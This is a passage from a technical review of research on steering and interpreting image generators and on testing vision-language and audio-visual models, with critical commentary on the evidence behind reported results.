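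Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that many of the strongest features for a concept respond to things like punctuation. A simpler method of steering adds the difference between average activations with and without the desired behavior. Steering with only the most relevant feature, and weakening it from token to token, beat this method on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. Kim and Ghadiyaram don't include the simpler method, which would be easy to try on a text encoder.

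The comparisons do include the negative prompt, in which the user lists what the picture should not contain. This is the image generator's closest equivalent to prompting. It reduces nudity on I2P to 0.74%, compared with 0.36% for Concept Steerers. On the adversarial prompts it still lets through 26.98%, compared with 4.28%. So for ordinary prompts this simple baseline achieves most of the reduction, and steering helps mainly when somebody is trying to get around the safeguard.

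### Steering inside the image network

Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that their method doesn't use the information in the image network, and that strong steering can change objects that should stay the same. For example, adding winter to a scene can change the design of a bench. They propose letting users choose a region of the picture to steer. A sparse autoencoder inside the image network can do this because each activation there belongs to a particular position, but it is hard to do with a shift in the text encoder.

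Two groups presented such methods at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues studied four blocks of SDXL-Turbo where the prompt influences the picture. They trained on images the model made in a single step from 1.5 million prompts. Changing features in one block altered the style or added objects. Changes in another block affected color and texture, and changes in a third affected small details. They then used the same features, without retraining, on models that take 4 or 20 steps.

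In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could predict roughly where objects would appear from the activations of the first step, when the model's own estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognizable. The predicted and actual areas overlapped by about 26%, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together.

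They then tried to move a bee, a book or a dog into one quarter of the picture, which worked in the first 40% of the process. In the next 40%, the layout was fixed, and adding the book features to a corner turned a teacup there into a book. Adding a cartoon feature early rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon, while adding it in the middle changed the style and kept the layout. In the last 20%, either kind of change affected only fine texture.

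Steering inside the network has its own difficulties. Tinaz and colleagues needed large changes to move objects, and they suspect that the U-Net's direct connections carry information around the layer they edit. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) steered FLUX.1, a large transformer, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", and negative steering removed only small details. The text encoder may be the better place to intervene for removing nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram also tested SDID, which steers along directions in the U-Net's bottleneck. It left nudity in 3.77% of the I2P images, compared with 0.36% for Concept Steerers. But SDID doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, and none of these papers compares sparse autoencoders in both places on the same benchmark.

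Shabalin and colleagues point out, however, that a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder is less useful for understanding the image network, because it is less likely to reveal the concepts that network itself uses. They also compared sparse-autoencoder features with single neurons of the same model, which *Revelio* does not do. The features were generally easier to interpret, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

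Later designs are meant to cover all timesteps with one dictionary. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) rescales a transformer's activations according to the timestep before encoding them, which reduced reconstruction error on new images from 0.0126 to 0.0102. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trains on the part of each step's activations that a linear formula can't predict from the previous step, so that features capture what is new at each step.

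To test this, they switched the prompt partway through generation and used a classifier to identify which of four steps the switch happened at. It was right 45% of the time with their features, compared with 31% for the same design without the prediction step and 25% for guessing. Using a separate dictionary for each timestep raised accuracy to 63%, but made it impossible to track one feature through the whole process. For steering, most of the differences between designs were within the margin of error, so these temporal designs have so far improved the description of the process more than the control over it.

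### Using the stages of generation

Two of the lab's methods use the order in which a picture takes shape, without a sparse autoencoder. The first, SCoPE, is designed for long prompts, from which generators often leave out details (Saichandran, Thomas and colleagues, 2025, *Progressive Prompt Detailing for Improved Alignment in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). GPT-4o writes simpler versions of the prompt, the simplest being something like "A cat rides a skateboard on a city street". The generator starts with that version and gradually moves to the full description.

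Each version *i* has a step *qᵢ* at which it counts most. At step *s*, counted from the start of generation, its weight is:

*wᵢ* = exp(−(*s* − *qᵢ*)² / 2*σ*²)

The program divides the weights by their sum and uses them to average the versions' text representations. If three versions are centered on steps 0, 6 and 12, and *σ* is 3, then at step 6 the middle version gets about 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each. A larger *σ* makes the change more gradual.

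On 1,600 prompts, SCoPE raised the score for matching the prompt from 79.2 to 87.3 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its image beat the ordinary one 83.88% of the time. But Saichandran and colleagues generated eight SCoPE images per prompt with different settings and kept the best match. They don't describe doing the same for the ordinary model. If all nine images were equally good on average, the best of the eight would beat the ninth about 89% of the time by luck. The result therefore gives little evidence that introducing details gradually helps. Comparing it with the best of eight ordinary images would show whether it does. The reported 0.7 extra seconds per image also leaves out the time spent generating the other seven candidates.

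The second method saves computing time. A diffusion transformer divides the picture into small patches and compares every patch with every other, which takes a lot of computation. *DDiT* (Kim, Ghadiyaram and Gadde, 2026) uses larger patches at steps that need less detail. Doubling the width of the patches in a 1024 × 1024 image cuts their number from 4,096 to 1,024 and makes generation about three times as fast.

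To choose the patch size, the program takes the changes at each point in the compressed image over three successive steps, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, and computes *d*₁ − 2*d*₂ + *d*₃. Steady changes of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0, while 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 give −0.6. If these values vary little within at least about 40% of the large patches, the program uses large patches for the next step. A picture of zebras behind a fence gets more small patches than an apple on a black background. Choosing the size needs no training, but the transformer needs some extra trained weights to handle larger patches.

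On the image generator FLUX.1, DDiT cuts the time per image from 12.0 to 5.5 seconds, a 2.18-fold speedup. The headline 3.52-fold speedup comes from combining DDiT with TeaCache, an existing method that reuses earlier calculations. People shown pairs of images by Kim, Ghadiyaram and Gadde judged the two equally good 61% of the time, favored the original 22% and favored DDiT 17%.

A simpler way to save time is to take fewer steps. FLUX.1 needs 6.72 seconds with 28 steps instead of 50, and its FID of 33.35 is about the same as DDiT's 33.42. DDiT is still faster, and it scores higher (1.028 against 1.011) on a measure that predicts which images people will like. The original model scores 1.029 on that measure.

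## Testing models that combine vision with language and sound

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It usually combines a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, with a language model that processes those numbers together with the question. The lab first worked with such a model in *Revelio*, where Kim and colleagues added features from Stable Diffusion to LLaVA, an open model that normally gets its image features from CLIP. The added features came from up_ft1, the Stable Diffusion layer that had been best for telling dog breeds apart.

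They scored the result on LLaVA-Bench by comparing LLaVA's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote. For comparison, they tried adding features from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions.

| Image features | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 56.6 |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 47.0 |
| CLIP and Stable Diffusion, *t* = 25 | 59.9 |
| CLIP and Stable Diffusion, *t* = 200 | 56.8 |

The DINOv2 result shows that extra features don't automatically help. But the gain from Stable Diffusion is only 3.3 points, and it almost disappears at *t* = 200. The same change of timestep lowered Diff-C's score on pets by less than two points. Either LLaVA is much more sensitive to noise in the features, or its scores vary by a few points by chance. Kim and colleagues give no error bars that would help decide. A small benchmark that uses a language model for grading can reveal a large failure,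 but confirming a three-point difference requires repeated training runs. On a second benchmark, MM-Vet, the diffusion features raised the score by 1.1 points to 26.4, which is further but still weak evidence that they help.

This experiment uses the internals of an image generator as input and doesn't examine LLaVA's internals. Three later studies from the lab mostly test models' behavior. According to the home page of Thomas, a doctoral student who worked on all three, the study of sound appeared in the Findings track of the CVPR conference and the study of generated videos at ECCV, both in 2026. The study of rotated shapes is a preprint.

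### When sight, sound and text disagree

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka, Akula, Thomas and Ghadiyaram tested how models handle conflicts between picture and sound. From about 20,000 short YouTube clips, they kept 658 in which a visible object makes a single clear sound. They made a conflicting copy of each by swapping in a sound from another category, such as a dog's bark in a clip of a church bell. Then they asked the models one question about the picture and one about the sound, with a list of categories to choose from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the eight existing models they tested and for a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they trained.

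| Model | Sound, matching clips | Sound, conflicting clips | Picture, matching clips | Picture, conflicting clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.37 | 24.95 | 97.90 | 95.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.21 | 9.42 | 96.71 | 91.91 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 57.39 | 14.58 | 92.88 | 83.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.60 | 25.16 | 76.68 | 58.72 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 36.12 | 18.46 | 56.35 | 36.11 |
| PandaGPT | 13.12 | 1.18 | 28.75 | 29.79 |
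| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after training | 88.14 | 79.79 | 94.68 | 94.37 |

The wrong sound hardly affects Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about the picture, while the wrong picture cuts its accuracy on sounds from 60% to 25%. Chen and colleagues conclude that vision dominates. Sound still affects the model's answers, though, and often makes them worse. When they silenced the matching clips, its accuracy on sounds rose from 60.37% to 95.55%, presumably because it inferred the missing sound from the picture, such as a bark from a dog.

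False captions greatly reduced some models' accuracy. When a caption such as "Vehicle" preceded the question, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 37.81% on pictures and from 46.60% to 11.98% on sounds. On pictures, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.9 points and Qwen3-Omni lost 0.6, so Chen and colleagues' claim that all the models rely too much on text is too broad for questions about pictures.

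This study also looks inside two of the models, though without a sparse autoencoder. Chen and colleagues measured attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes at a given layer. Text received about 81% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni and 56% in VideoLLaMA2. They then left out the text and compared how much attention the video received under the two questions:

*d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / *s*

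Here *μ*₁ is the average attention to the video when the question is about the picture, *μ*₂ is the average when it is about the sound, and *s* is the typical spread. Averages of 0.6 and 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 give *d* = 1. In Qwen2.5-Omni, *d* was positive and grew when picture and sound conflicted, so the model shifts its attention toward whichever one the question is about. Chen and colleagues consider this shift too weak, and it became stronger after their training. But they didn't change the attention weights directly to see whether the answers would change, so it is unclear whether the stronger shift caused the improvement.

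They paired each of 1,207 other clips with ten wrong soundtracks and used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Omni to answer both questions. Its accuracy on conflicting sounds rose from 25% to 80%, far above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been fine-tuned for the task. In a separate test, they trained on only half of the categories. Accuracy on conflicting sounds in the other half rose from 24.6% to 55.1%, so much of the improvement carried over to new sounds.

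False captions also misled the trained model less, although it had never seen any in training. Its accuracy with false captions reached 91.88% on pictures but only 28.63% on sounds. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on sounds in matching clips from 88.14% to 58.46%. Chen and colleagues suspect that it first describes the picture and then answers from that description.

The trained model also still has trouble with silence. Chen and colleagues removed either the picture or the sound and added the option "None of the above". The model chose this option 90.27% of the time when the frames were black and the question was about the picture, up from 10.94%. It never chose it when the clip was silent and the question was about the sound. They think the model still infers the sound from the picture. But when the option wasn't available, its answers to silent clips matched the visible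 object only 16.17% of the time, so most of its wrong answers probably have another cause.

Other groups have since found similar problems. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) found that models that take sound and text consistently favored the text when the two contradicted each other. The researchers presented the two in both orders to separate a preference for text from a preference for whatever comes first. *C³PO* (2026) is a benchmark that includes conflicts between the senses. People still did much better on it than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and smaller open models often failed completely when the inputs conflicted.

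### Recognizing a rotated shape

People can match two letters in an alphabet they have never seen by comparing their shapes. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this too. They showed a model two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs were an image and a rotated copy of it, and half were two different images. The images were printed and handwritten English letters, 1,623 characters from 50 scripts, and photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from the PACS dataset.

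They tested six models and found that most errors were missed matches. The table shows the percentage of rotated pairs that each of four models recognized. The letters and characters were rotated by 10° to 90°, and the photographs and sketches by 90°, 180° or 270°.

| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English letters | 5.34 | 31.62 | 53.42 | 78.63 |
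| Handwritten English letters | 26.92 | 11.97 | 39.10 | 36.97 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 13.62 | 13.53 | 70.19 | 55.10 |
| Photographs | 55.33 | 29.17 | 99.00 | 85.33 |
| Sketches | 14.50 | 5.67 | 84.83 | 73.17 |

Nine people who tried 60 pairs from five of the letter sets made no mistakes and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on recognizing what they see and lack a general grasp of shape. Their results on size support this. When the second image showed a character at a different size, all six models were right at least 95% of the time on English letters but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts.

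The rotation results fit less well. Counting both kinds of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 76.90% of the time on the 50 scripts but only 68.27% on handwritten English, which is surely more familiar to it. GPT-5.2 scored 75.55% and 67.84%. The advantage of photographs over sketches may also have a simpler explanation, because a photograph has colors and textures that a model can match without identifying the object.

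The wording of the question matters more than Qiu and colleagues suggest. Qwen2.5-VL-32B nearly always answered "no" to the original question. When they had it choose between two statements instead, its accuracy on printed letters rose from 52.56% to 90.49%. On the 50 scripts it rose only from 52.00% to 65.30%, because the model accepted many pairs of different characters. Gemini's accuracy barely changed with the wording, so its errors are harder to blame on the prompt.

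Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped GPT-5.2 considerably. On Braille, the share of rotated pairs it recognized rose from 7.69% to 73.08%, while its accuracy on non-matching pairs fell only from 100% to 92.31%. The same examples made Gemini miss more matches on Braille. Both models have successors, which may do better.

Most of this work concerns behavior, but Qiu and colleagues also examined the vision encoders. They trained a linear classifier to pick the rotation angle from nine options, using an encoder's features for an image and its rotated copy. On scripts it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 83.3% of the time with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 78.3% with SigLIP, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Yet the full Qwen2.5-VL-7B model was right only 50.72% of the time when asked whether one character was a rotated copy of another. Idefics2, which uses SigLIP, did little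 better at 53.55%.

The encoders therefore contain information about rotation that the complete models don't use. But the classifier had an easier task. Both images in its pairs always showed the same character, so it didn't have to reject a different character. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the encoders retain everything the models need.

The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Qiu and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 3,729 sketches with descriptions like "a sketch of a dog". They left the vision encoder unchanged and included no examples of rotation. On 200 new sketches, the trained model recognized 81.50% of rotated pairs, up from 12.72%, and still rejected every pair of different images. So the encoder must already have supplied enough information for most of these sketches. But the model may have just learned to name both objects and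 compare the names. Testing it on the 50 scripts would help show whether it had become better at comparing shapes.

### Judging how people move in generated videos

Developers also use vision-language models to judge generated videos, which requires noticing flaws such as a limb that bends the wrong way. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (Thomas, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with its own measure. The researchers had five video generators continue the same starting frames of people doing ten activities, such as push-ups or throwing a discus, which produced 300 clips. Human raters scored how well each clip showed the activity and how natural the movement looked.

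To build their measure, Thomas and colleagues trained a small network on real videos of the same activities. Its inputs describe the person's pose, body shape, orientation, joint positions and appearance in every frame, along with how each of these changes from frame to frame. The training brings videos of the same activity close together and pushes away copies with shuffled, reversed or frozen frames. Two scores follow from this, and lower is better for both:

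*S*cons = ‖*z* − *c*‖

*S*temp = average of ‖*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ‖

*S*cons compares the generated video's position *z* with the average position *c* of real videos of that activity. *S*temp measures how far the video moves between neighboring frames, so sudden jumps raise it.

The agreement with human ratings is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Judge | Right activity | Natural movement |
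|---|---|---|
| *S*cons | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| *S*temp | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Other people | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The new scores clearly beat GPT-5, although they had the advantage of training on the ten activities in the test. With 23 activities, again all used in training, agreement was 0.59 and 0.56, against 0.46 and 0.39 for GPT-5. *S*temp also ranked four other generators in the same order as people did, on activities outside its training. *S*cons can't do this, because it needs real videos of the activity.

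*S*temp gives a frozen video an excellent score because its neighboring frames are identical, even if the person should be doing jumping jacks. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. *S*cons detects frozen frames, so it makes sense to use the two scores together.

Ghadiyaram was affiliated with Runway at the time, and Runway supplied computing resources and one of the generators. This doesn't seem to have biased the comparison, since people preferred the open model Wan2.2 to Runway's, and the new scores also ranked it higher. The study offers a way to find bad videos but not to generate better ones. It evaluates only finished videos, so it doesn't show where in a generator the mistakes arise.

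### Looking inside vision-language models

None of these three studies uses a sparse autoencoder, and Kim and Ghadiyaram mention steering multimodal representations only as a plan. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) have already done both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, they trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and used them to steer LLaVA. They set one feature to a chosen value at every position in the image, decoded the result and passed it to the unchanged language model, which let them insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it. *SAE++* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to multimodal language models.

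Pach and colleagues also compared these features with CLIP's single neurons. They scored each feature or neuron by how similar the images that activate it are, giving more weight to stronger activations. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. The best neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01. In a sparse autoencoder with no more features than the layer has neurons, the best features scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

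The gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference between sparse features and raw neurons. Before scoring a neuron, Pach and colleagues rescale its activations so that the lowest becomes zero. A sparse feature is already at zero for most images, but a raw neuron ends up above zero for almost all of them, so almost every image counts toward its score. That score can be close to zero even if the images that activate the neuron most strongly share a concept.

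Steering LLaVA through CLIP shows that the language model responds to changes in the visual features, but it doesn't explain why a model would fail to use visual information it already has. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *VLMs Need Words*. They marked a point in one image and asked the model which of four points in a second image matched it. They then checked which of the four had the representation most similar to the marked point's inside the language model.

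Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 99.7% of the time with common shapes such as stars. With random squiggles, its accuracy fell to 57.1%, even though the internal comparison picked the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues chose the best layer for the internal comparison after seeing the results, which inflates its score somewhat but is very unlikely to explain the whole 29-point gap between 57.1% and 86.1%.

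Their explanation is that the model turns what it sees into words and then compares the words. They checked this with the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate states as if they were its final output. In Gemma 3, the states for a star shape moved from unrelated words through "triangle" and "pointed" to "star". The states for unknown shapes never settled on a distinctive word. Teaching a model made-up names for the squiggles improved its matching. Training it directly on the matching task worked even better and relied less on names.

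This plausibly explains part of what Qiu and colleagues saw. In both studies, the vision encoder provides information that the answers don't reflect, and learning to describe the images helps. But a lack of names can't explain all of the rotation failures. Qwen3-VL-8B presumably has names for printed English letters, and it matched them perfectly when they differed only in size, yet it recognized just 0.21% of them after rotation. Its tendency to answer "no" to the rotation question is probably a larger cause of that failure.

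The explanation for conflicts between sight and sound is less developed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models represent sound weakly. But their training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on matching sounds from 46.60% to 88.14% with only 1,207 original clips, which suggests that the model already had much of the information and had to learn to use it. Researchers could help test this by training a sparse autoencoder on the model's vision encoder, suppressing the features for a visible dog, and checking whether the model then reports the ringing phone on the soundtrack.
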